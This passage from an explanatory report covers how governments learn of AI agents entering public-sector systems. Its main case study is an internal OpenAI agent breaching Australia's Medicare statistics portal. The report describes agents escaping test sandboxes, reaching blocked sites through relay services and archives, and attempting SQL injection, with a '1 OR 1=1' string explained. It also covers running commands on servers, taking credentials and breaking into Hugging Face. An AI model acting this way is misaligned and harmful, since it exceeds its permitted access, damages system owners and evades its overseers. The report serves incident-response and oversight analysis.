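# Government preparedness for AI agents that reach public-sector systems

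## How governments learn that an AI agent has reached their systems

An AI agent is an AI model that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps without a person approving each one. By contrast, a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent asked which of four US states had the most school counsellors for each pupil bullied over race may search the web, find the federal education department's statistics site, work out which number the site uses for each state, and send many requests before it answers. The developer is the company that trains and runs the model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest.

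US officials now say "super intelligence" (SI) where most people say AI, but they mean much the same thing by an "agent". The US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which defines SI agents as systems that take in information from an environment and act on it autonomously towards a specified goal.

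In 2026, AI agents reached government websites and networks in several countries. An OpenAI agent, for example, breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Some of the agents were developers' own models doing research or test tasks, including internal models, which a developer is still training or testing, often without the safeguards of the released product. Attackers used others. An agent incident is an event in which an AI agent acts on an outside system in a way that neither the system's owner nor the agent's developer authorised. Agencies often learned of these incidents from someone else, weeks or months later.

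### How an agent reaches a public website

An agent can browse a site much as a person does, by loading a page, reading it and clicking a link. This is slow, and many statistics sites also have a faster data service that supplies the figures for their charts. Each request to the service is a web address that specifies a survey year, a measure and a state, and the service returns the matching figures. An agent that has worked out the pattern can skip the page and write thousands of these addresses.

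An AI agent can also put information into a government's system by submitting a form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, disclosed on 9 October 2026, includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the cases in that disclosure involved sites run by US federal, state and local agencies.

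A developer usually limits what an agent's tools can open, but an agent can get around the limit by having another website, a relay service, fetch the page. Claude did this with services that shorten web addresses. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found a larger example in Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves a copy of a page on demand. The agent gives the archive an address and reads the saved copy, so the government's server deals only with the archive.

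### From a fair question to a break-in

Very little separates ordinary use of a website from an attack on it, as the US Department of Education's civil rights statistics site shows. A request for one state's figure is legitimate, since the site exists to answer such queries. Cable and colleagues counted more than 200,000 requests from agents to the site on 17 June 2026, which is aggressive collection. Each request may ask only for public data, but the volume can strain a server. On some government sites, the agents also broke explicit usage policies.

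One of the many requests contained the text "1 OR 1=1" where a state's number belonged. This is an SQL injection, an attempt to make a website's database run commands by entering them where the site expects ordinary input. If the site pastes the text unchecked into its database query, the database returns every row where the state is number 1 or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every row, regardless of the filter the site meant to apply. The attempt failed, and Cable and colleagues found no case in their data of an agent obtaining anything that was not already public.

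A successful intrusion gives the agent access to something the owner keeps from the public, or lets it change something. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an intrusion at a private company. An internal model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, then broke into the company's application using an SQL injection and login details from an exposed debugging page.

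It is not always clear whether an agent is hacking a system or using it normally. Anthropic's October disclosure has a category for Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee. This may involve no hacking in the usual sense, even though the owner had clearly restricted access. At the Department of Education, the agents tried 0, −1, 99 and 999 as state numbers in the 40 seconds before the injection attempt. A statistician confused by the data might try the same numbers, and Cable and colleagues say they cannot tell what the requests were for without the agents' reasoning.

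### Why the traffic is hard to recognise

A web server typically logs the time of each request, the address requested, the network address it came from, and a label identifying the visiting software. These details are not enough to establish whether the visitor was an AI agent. The sender chooses the label, and the network address may belong to a relay or to a cloud company with thousands of customers. An agent that controls a real browser sends the same information the browser normally sends. A high volume of requests isn't proof either, because search engines and researchers' scripts also collect pages in bulk.

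Honest labels on AI traffic are of limited help. OpenAI's web-fetching service identifies itself as ChatGPT-User, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that researchers used traffic from it, together with network addresses associated with OpenAI, to connect the company to agents on a German wiki. But the same service opens pages for ordinary ChatGPT customers, so the label alone can't distinguish a customer's request from a training run.

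Logs also don't reliably show whether an incident was an accident or an attack. On 30 November CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks (AOFs), its term for software that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that, according to the alert, these tools add speed and scale but don't change attackers' techniques or targets. So a criminal's agent may send exactly the same "1 OR 1=1" that a developer's agent sends while looking up school statistics. The remedies differ, since an attack calls for defence against an adversary and an accident calls for the developer to control its own model.

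### Three ways of finding out

An agency's own logs and alarms are the best evidence of which data left its systems, whether an injected command ran, and what changed. They are weak evidence of who did it and why. They also depend on somebody noticing, and public data leaving through a public data service is unlikely to set off an alarm. Even break-ins can go unnoticed. Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations by July 2026, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact that month had detected nothing.

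Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and datasets, did much better. Its security team caught an intruder in its production systems in July, and on 16 July the company announced that an AI agent was responsible. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before OpenAI's staff made contact about it. Yet it took four more days to establish whose agent it was. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company first got in touch on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies shared their findings. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. A government department with good intrusion detection should likewise expect to know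 that something got in but to need the developer to identify it.

The developer can keep a transcript, the stored record of what a model read, wrote and did, and use it to identify the model, the task and the sequence of steps. The victim lacks this record. It helps establish whether an event meets the official US definition of an "SI control incident", which covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take. A web server's log doesn't show whether anyone directed the agent's actions.

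A developer can send a notice only if it has looked for an incident, found one and decided to disclose it, and the notice cannot establish everything that happened on the victim's side. It is also the developer's account of its own model, and the first version may be wrong. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real companies because the models took them for part of a simulated exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, withdrew much of that explanation. The models' reasoning had leaned towards the convenient conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and the company regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. An organisation that relied only on the July notice would still have the milder explanation.

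Governments can also learn from outsiders, who were a surprisingly productive source in 2026. Agents that pass through public services leave traces that anyone can search for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a Reuters story in early September described thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, trading answers to a timed test on a wiki. Within hours of that story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, was sharing further sites. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki's visitors had used. A volunteer group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

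This method cannot find an agent that went straight to a government server, because the only records are then the server's log and the developer's transcript. Attribution is also uncertain. At the Department of Education, more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute similar attempts on Library and Archives Canada to OpenAI, though the tactics match. Outsiders must also infer what a developer knew. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities with links to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. The timing makes that inference reasonable, but an agency trying to establish when a company knew would want the company's records.

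### Transcript review, and why the government cases surfaced late

In transcript review, a developer searches stored records of what its models did, usually after the event. This became urgent in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the intruder at Hugging Face had been a group of its own models, which it was testing for hacking ability with safeguards reduced. The test environment was supposed to have no open internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service they could use to install software, used it to get out of the test environment, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

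Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents and found three intrusions into private organisations among 141,006 test runs. In each, Claude had been told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but an error in the setup, which an outside testing company had built, had left the internet open. In August, while compiling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth intrusion, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model had accidentally disabled its intended target and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from stopping. It then gained administrator-level access to a stranger's system and read one person's personal information.

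Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It says a first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about one in fifty, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported finding the same four intrusions and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This did not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic considers the cases it disclosed in October, some involving government websites, significantly less severe.

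Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had looked before. The company watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterward, on only a sample of test transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Two of the three intrusions that Anthropic found in July each took place in a single run, so a random review of one run in ten would have had a 90% chance of missing each one.

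Government sites were in the same position as other sites. On 10 August, DiMolfetta's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) reported warnings from former officials and security experts that ageing systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks. The injection attempt at the Department of Education had taken place almost eight weeks before that article, but it became public only in late September, when, as Cable and colleagues note, a department spokesperson said it had seen no impact on its services. On 28 September, DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026) added the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission to the list of agencies whose data OpenAI's agents had accessed.

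### Who defends public systems

In the United States, each federal agency is responsible for its own systems, CISA helps defend the civilian ones, and the FBI investigates intrusions. State governments are responsible for their own sites. Australian departments are also responsible for their own security. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of an intelligence agency called the Australian Signals Directorate, advises them and provides incident response. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, supports departments in much the same way. In Canada, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment, helps defend federal systems, while a separate department, Shared Services Canada, runs much of their infrastructure.

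The government bodies that know most about AI models are the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, in the United States. The October guidance calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Both bodies test models, but neither is responsible for guarding a department's website. A developer reporting that an agent has reached a government system therefore has several plausible contacts, and a report sent to the wrong one can go without action.

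### Measuring the delay

Three measures make the cases comparable. Time to discovery runs from the agent's act until the developer or anyone else identifies it. Time to notice runs from then until the affected agency hears of the act. Time to escalation runs from when the agency receives a notice until the officials responsible for a national response know about the act.

Anthropic's July cases illustrate both time to discovery and time to notice. The earliest intrusion dated to April and the company identified it on 24 July, so time to discovery was around three months. It sent notices on 27 July, so time to notice was three days. For the January intrusion, time to discovery was about seven months. At the Department of Education, only the sum of the two is clear. A hundred days passed between the injection attempt on 17 June and 25 September, when Cable and colleagues told the department.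 Splitting that figure requires the date on which somebody first recognised the attempt, and the researchers and OpenAI may have recognised it on different dates.

A legal duty to report mainly affects how quickly a company notifies the government after it discovers an intrusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that such duties begin only when a company knows about an intrusion, and that finding out is expensive. A three-day reporting deadline would not have revealed an intrusion any sooner when the transcript recording it went unread from January to August.

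The July disclosures do not show how long a government takes to escalate an incident, because no government was the victim in them. OpenAI's records show the same kind of gap inside a company. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, after a further alert, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the board meant. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

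## OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the federal agency that administers Medicare, runs the site. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

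The government's side of the case is unusually well documented. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a timeline that is in places accurate to the minute. The timeline shows how long the government took to pass the developer's notice up to the people who run its national response, something the July disclosures could not show.

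### A question about skin medicines

The agent broke into the portal while doing research, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces much of OpenAI's explanation. The company had asked the model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI asks its models many questions like this during training and evaluation because users might ask similar ones, and it expects the models to answer from published statistics. OpenAI never intended to release this experimental model, which lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products.

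When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he assumed there were commercial reasons for looking into spending on particular medicines, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). By OpenAI's account, the work was closer to a practice exercise.

The exercise required knowing each place's population and its spending on one class of medicines. A statistics site can publish all its figures without offering that combination. OpenAI says the model had difficulty finding the information and then took actions the company had not authorised.

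The agent first tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a federal agency that publishes health and welfare statistics. Information Age reports that the agent tried to get non-public medical data there and failed. OpenAI says its agents used outside browsing and download services to collect aggregate statistics, including from the AIHW's website, much as other agents used a Portuguese web archive to read government pages. It says they also queried the data behind charts directly and, separately, tried to get past access controls without success. The material they downloaded appears to have been public, and OpenAI reports no compromise of the AIHW's systems.

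An unauthorised attempt to get past an access control is an agent incident even if it fails, and neither the AIHW nor OpenAI had authorised this one. The AIHW waited longest to hear about it. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the AIHW on 24 September, about 14 weeks after the attempt and on the same day that Australians learned of the Medicare breach from the news.

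### Inside the portal

After the AIHW, the agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between about 4am and 5am eastern Australian time on Friday 19 June. The portal held aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies, and researchers and academics used it often.

In the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese describes an agent that ran into repeated blocks and looked for ways around them. It got around them by sending instructions through the portal's public reporting interface, and the server carried them out. The agent needed no account or password.

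A reporting service normally passes a visitor's choices, such as a date range or a type of medicine, to a program that builds a table. The program should treat this input only as choices, but some of what the agent sent ran as commands. An SQL injection relies on the same kind of mistake, but sends the commands to the database. This agent could also reach files on the server.

The agent used the access to list the server's files and read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings. It also created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI later said publicly that the agent had also reviewed source code and technical information about the system and retrieved aggregate statistics, while still looking for the figure it had originally sought.

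Most of this fits OpenAI's explanation quite well. Reading a program's source code is a good way to find out where it stores a number. The test file is harder to explain, because creating a file on someone else's server doesn't help answer a question about skin medicines. A professional hired to test a server's security might create one to prove that an intruder could change things. Creating a file can also help get data out, since an intruder who can't see a command's output on the web page can save the output to a file and open that instead. The agent's transcript, which OpenAI holds, would probably show why the agent created the file.

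Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a fence that was not "particularly high". He called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since been made public. His account is fair about the loss but less reassuring about the agent, which got past a barrier to obtain a figure that nobody urgently needed.

### Patient records, credentials and lasting access

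OpenAI first described the damage in an email to Services Australia on 10 September. Its security team wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials (passwords and keys used to log in), deleted data, or established ongoing access. Ongoing access means a way to get back in later, such as a hidden account.

By 28 September one item on that list, credentials, had changed. The statement that Gibson reproduces lists credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. Stanciuc also reports that the model took login credentials. The email was therefore wrong about credentials, or at least out of date within 18 days.

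One possible explanation is that the credentials were in the settings files OpenAI had already mentioned. Such files often contain the passwords a program uses to reach other systems, and a reviewer could record that the agent read a file without noticing the passwords in it. Whatever its cause, the error matters because an agency told that no credentials were involved has less reason to change its passwords immediately.

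The rest of OpenAI's list has held up better. In late September the company still had no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed. Albanese told reporters that no personal information was believed to have been accessed and that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of Services Australia's network, though investigations were continuing. A lack of evidence does not establish that nothing happened, and OpenAI's records cover only what its own model did. Anyone who found the flaw could have used it, so ruling out access by others would require evidence from the server.

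### 19 June, not 18 July

Reports of the breach give three different dates. AsiaOne reports that Albanese said the agent got in on 18 July. In the transcript of his press conference, he says "On June 18", and the timeline from the tabled documents puts the break-in early on 19 June.

The two June dates refer to the same moment. When it is 4am on 19 June in Canberra, it is 11am on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The July date is a mistake, and 19 June is correct in Australian time. The breach therefore came about a day after an agent tried to inject a command into the US Department of Education's statistics site.

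If the intrusion had happened a month later, on 18 July, OpenAI's agents would still have been breaking into outside systems a week after the attack on Hugging Face began. The gap between the intrusion and its discovery would also have been 25 days instead of 54, which would make OpenAI look faster than it was.

### How OpenAI found it

OpenAI did not detect the break-in as it happened. After the Hugging Face incident, it began reviewing its earlier training and evaluation activity, including "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted in Information Age. The security team had documented the Medicare incident internally by 12 August, which roughly matches the mid-August date in OpenAI's public statements.

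Nobody seems to have been looking during roughly the first month, between 19 June and 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack. The search then took up to three more weeks. Without the Hugging Face attack, there might have been no search, and the record of an intrusion into an Australian government server could have gone unread among billions of others.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma, head of research at the security company Manifold Security, who thought the slow detection on both sides was the main lesson of the case. Sharma argued that if one of the best-resourced AI companies couldn't see its own agent probing someone else's system in real time, other organisations that use agents should assume they can't either unless they monitor what the agents do. This seems right about OpenAI, because it had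 every command the agent sent, and a list of files from someone else's server is an obvious warning sign.

The same review in mid-August identified activity at all four Australian bodies that OpenAI later named: Services Australia, the AIHW, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. OpenAI did not notify any of them for another four weeks.

### An email at 2.42am

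OpenAI's notice reached Services Australia at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September, which was mid-morning on 9 September in San Francisco. The company sent it to an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security problems.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relies largely on the Guardian's reporting, describes a five-paragraph message in which OpenAI named the affected Medicare statistics page and a downloadable report. OpenAI said one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and described what the model had read and written. It offered to brief the agency's security teams and provide supporting evidence.

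Services Australia's cybersecurity team checked the inbox once a day, in what the documents call a "daily sweep". The team found OpenAI's email at 2.12pm on Friday 11 September, thirty-five and a half hours after it arrived.

OpenAI's email reported that its model had already entered the portal and had read and written files there. The email described this as a "security vulnerability" and arrived in the inbox for vulnerability reports, which was checked daily. A daily check is reasonable for an inbox that mostly receives tips about possible weaknesses, many of which presumably come to nothing, but it is less suited to reports of actual intrusions.

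Services Australia then handled it as a vulnerability report. The team began triage on Friday afternoon. On Monday 14 September, staff started "initial validation", which meant checking whether the flaw was real. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives an early warning about "a potential vulnerability". Work to fix the problem and harden the system was under way the same day. Overnight, analysts in the agency's Cyber Security Operation Centre investigated further. The centre is staffed around the clock, including weekends, but according to the published timeline its analysts joined only on Monday night.

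On Tuesday 15 September the team confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find weak points. Services Australia reported the matter to the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day.

Services Australia was sensible to check a stranger's claim before raising the alarm, but the check covered only whether the flaw existed, which the agency could test for itself. OpenAI already knew in detail what the agent had done with the flaw in June and had offered to explain. Replying on Friday afternoon to ask for the evidence might have achieved more than four days of validation.

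### From the inbox to the Prime Minister

The rest of the government did not get involved immediately after the flaw was confirmed. According to the tabled documents, nine days passed after OpenAI's email before the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute had all been informed. Nine days from 10 September is Saturday 19 September, which fits Albanese's recollection that he and his office heard "on the weekend". He said Services Australia had told Gallagher, the responsible minister, at the end of the preceding week.

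The email went unread for the first day and a half of the nine days. Triage, the weekend and validation took until 15 September, when the flaw was confirmed and the Australian Cyber Security Centre knew about it. For the remaining four days, the agency had both confirmation of the flaw and a written statement from the developer that an AI model had used it.

Albanese explained that on 15 September it "wasn't clear what the details were". That was true, but the government had done little to find out. Bot Mutiny, again relaying the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI had offered a briefing twelve days earlier, and the Prime Minister had known about the breach for about three days. According to Gallagher, the government became sure of what the agent had done only after a technical briefing with OpenAI that same day.

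The slow escalation probably did little to prolong the danger at the portal, because technical staff had started on the fix on 14 September without waiting for anyone senior. It may have mattered more for other agencies. OpenAI also told Victoria's health department on 10 September, but it did not tell the New South Wales crime statistics bureau until 18 September or the AIHW until 24 September. A national cyber official who read the email on 11 September would have had reason to ask OpenAI which other Australian systems its models had touched, and OpenAI had by then known the answer for a month.

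### The announcement

Albanese was in New York for the UN General Assembly when he made the breach public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also there and addressed the Security Council on 23 September, calling for strong global standards on AI safeguards. Albanese spoke to Altman by telephone and then held his press conference. Reports date it to either 23 or 24 September because it was afternoon in New York and early the next day in Australia. CNA had published the story by 6.44am Canberra time.

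The announcement came 14 days after OpenAI's email and 97 days after the break-in. Albanese said the government was putting the facts to the public as soon as possible, and the technical briefing had taken place only a day or so earlier. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. The company and the government had apparently not settled who would tell the public, or when.

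Albanese announced a taskforce to review the incident, and Gallagher said the portal had been closed and its data moved to more secure systems. Marles said it was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems.

### What Services Australia's monitoring caught

Services Australia's monitoring does not appear to have alerted anyone to the break-in. The timeline from the tabled documents has no entry for the agency between the morning of 19 June and the arrival of OpenAI's email. AsiaOne reports that the government's inquiry would examine how Australian security agencies had failed to detect the breach before OpenAI revealed it, so the government was already assuming that they had missed it. In September, Services Australia's staff took two days to establish that there was "a potential vulnerability", which they would hardly have needed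 if they had received an alert in June about somebody using it.

It is less clear whether the monitoring recorded anything. A server can log an intrusion without anybody reading the log. Albanese cited advice from Services Australia when he said that the agent had written files to the internal server, which may mean that the agency had found its own evidence by 24 September. It may equally have been repeating OpenAI's email, which mentioned the test file. A forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate was then still under way, and its findings would be the best evidence of what the monitoring recorded.

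Missing the agent's activity was partly excusable. The agent didn't use a stolen password or guess one, so there were no failed logins. It sent its instructions through an interface built to take requests from anyone, on a site whose data was mostly public. But some of its activity was conspicuous on the server. A program that normally builds tables of health statistics started listing files, and a new file appeared that no administrator had put there. Security software can check for both. The published record doesn't establish whether the portal had such software, and an agency might well have decided that a site with no personal information wasn't worth the expense.

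### Whose delay was it?

The dates allow all three measures of delay to be worked out in full.

| Measure | From | To | Days | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to discovery | 19 June, the break-in | 12 August, OpenAI's internal record | up to 54 | Mainly OpenAI's |
| Time to notice | 12 August | 10 September, the email | about 29 | OpenAI's |
| Time to escalation | 10 September | 19 September, national officials informed | 9 | The government's |

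Time to discovery is "up to" 54 days because OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but may have spotted it sooner. If it did, the time to notice was longer by the same number of days, so the total is still 83 days. Bot Mutiny gives a total of 84 because it counts from 18 June, the American date.

The figure of nine days depends on who counts as responsible for a national response. The Australian Cyber Security Centre knew about the case after five days, while the officials who coordinate across government and the institute that specialises in AI knew after nine. Nine days is the better figure here because the case raised questions about a developer's conduct and about other agencies that a technical response team could not settle alone.

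On these figures, OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days and the government for nine. Services Australia shares some responsibility for the first 54, since better monitoring of its own server could have shortened that period. OpenAI alone was responsible for the next 29 days, because it knew what had happened and whose server it was while the flaw remained open to others. Services Australia's testers confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had found it and at least 34 days after OpenAI had recorded it.

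Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to notify the government and then sent an email to "just the public mailbox". When a reporter asked how long the government had taken to retrieve the email from that mailbox, Albanese spoke instead about 15 September and the report to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. He did not mention the delay of a day and a half that tabled documents later revealed.

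His complaint about the mailbox is partly fair. The address was a genuine channel for security reports, and an engineer who looked up how to report a flaw to Services Australia would have found it. But OpenAI had other contacts in Canberra. Bot Mutiny relays a Guardian report that Marles met Altman earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew of it at the time, though OpenAI's security team had known for weeks.

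OpenAI says it waited 29 days because it wanted to finish its investigation and give each agency a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But early notices can be wrong. Anthropic sent its July notices within three days and later withdrew much of its first public explanation.

The explanation still doesn't fit what OpenAI sent. After four weeks, the detailed account was five paragraphs long and wrong about the credentials, so the warning to Services Australia was both late and unreliable. The agency first needed to know which page had the flaw and that someone had used it, and those facts required the least investigation. Had OpenAI been as quick as Anthropic, the agency would have had them around 15 August, and corrections could have followed.

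OpenAI has since conceded most of this. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, the company apologised and acknowledged that it should have responded better. When Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its initial responses "fell short".

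The company also says it has tightened network restrictions on its research models, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access. These measures should make a repeat less likely, and the monitoring should help OpenAI discover one sooner. But they would not have got the August finding to Canberra any faster, because that depended on someone at OpenAI deciding to send a short, incomplete warning and someone at Services Australia recognising it as a report of an intrusion.

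## Australia's government-wide review and planned law

On 24 September 2026, the day Australians learned of the Medicare breach, the government set up a taskforce led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) to carry out a "rapid review". Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the taskforce was to assess whether Australia's laws, governance and information sharing were fit for a cyber incident involving AI. PM&C worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The Office of AI, a new unit within PM&C, also took part, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

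The review came close to self-assessment, since every body on the list belonged to the government. Services Australia, which had been slow to act on OpenAI's email, helped review how well the government had responded. Involving its staff made sense because they knew better than anyone what had happened.

### What agencies had to check

The terms of reference cover five subjects: how incidents and vulnerabilities are reported, who does what inside government, what AI firms must tell officials, whether existing offences and penalties deter anyone, and how to strengthen agencies' networks. They neither require any agency to search its records for visits by AI agents nor set out a method for doing so.

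Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reports that a separate forensic investigation of the Medicare breach, which ASD supported, was also checking whether other government systems were affected. By early October the Department of Home Affairs, which sets security policy for federal agencies, had also directed them to run a stocktake of their legacy systems, meaning old technology they still rely on, Bot Mutiny reports.

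A stocktake can find weak portals before an agent does, but it can't show whether an agent has already entered one. It could also miss recent mistakes. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, studied archived copies of the Medicare portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had switched on guest access.

In May 2026, the month before the breach, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* warned agencies that advanced AI made known flaws and legacy systems more dangerous, and predicted a "vulnerability storm". iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the advisory pointed agencies to ASD's existing list of basic protections and told them they did not need the most advanced models to stay safe.

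### The other Australian systems

Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported on 24 September that three other government systems were "potentially compromised". Four days later, OpenAI said the systems belonged to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). OpenAI says its models did not access any individual's records in these systems.

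According to OpenAI, a model used the New South Wales bureau's public crime-mapping tool, and the system returned its configuration, some operational logs and details about the website. The returned data did not include information about victims or offenders, but an intruder could use it to plan a further attack.

In Victoria, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key, a kind of password that one program uses to get data from another. They used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics from a health reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear whether this information should have been accessible. That uncertainty is plausible because some websites deliberately include a key in their public code so that visitors' browsers can load charts. The Victorian department would know whether it meant to publish this key.

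The AIHW case looks the least serious because the attempts to bypass its access controls failed, but the agents may have tried more than once. Bot Mutiny cites research by Transluce, a non-profit lab, linking OpenAI to agents that tried SQL injection and similar techniques on the AIHW and two US sites during May and June. OpenAI told The Record that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing.

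The list of four was also incomplete. By 10 October, OpenAI had reported a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Anthropic told the same parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

Almost all of this information comes from the developers. No forensic report on any of the systems is public, and neither are OpenAI's records of what the agents did. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was a "clear indication" that the Medicare agent had not obtained anyone's personal details. This was slightly firmer than his September statement, but it was not a published finding.

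Server logs could provide an independent check, if they still exist. No public account gives the agencies' retention periods, which matter because notification was delayed. If the agencies deleted web logs after 90 days, for example, Services Australia would have had a week to save the relevant entries, because it received OpenAI's email 83 days after the break-in. The AIHW heard after 97 days, when its entries would already have been deleted.

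The logs would also help settle a dispute about what happened at the Medicare portal. The Record found that the site's code sent visitors' queries to a service that required no login, and suggested that the files the agent "wrote" may have been chart images that the portal creates whenever anyone requests a chart. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was still unclear whether the episode would count as a hack. That doubt was reasonable at the time, but OpenAI has since said that its model ran commands, retrieved credentials and read source code, and the company has little reason to exaggerate such an admission.

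### Britain, Canada and New Zealand

Britain, Canada and New Zealand had similar reasons to look at their own systems. All three belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with Australia and the United States, and agents had already probed Canada's national archive.

Their published advice is general. Cyber Daily reported on a Five Eyes warning in June 2026 that urged organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security fixes faster, deal with legacy technology and rehearse their response to a breach. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, gave much the same advice in *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, which recommends replacing or isolating old systems where possible. This advice overlaps with Australia's stocktake but is only a recommendation.

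Neither document orders a government-wide search for past visits by AI agents. It is unclear from the advice whether any of the three governments has ordered one separately. Australia's response is a modest standard for comparison, since its stocktake concerned old technology and its forensic investigation began with a breach that OpenAI had reported.

### Eighteen recommendations and a withheld report

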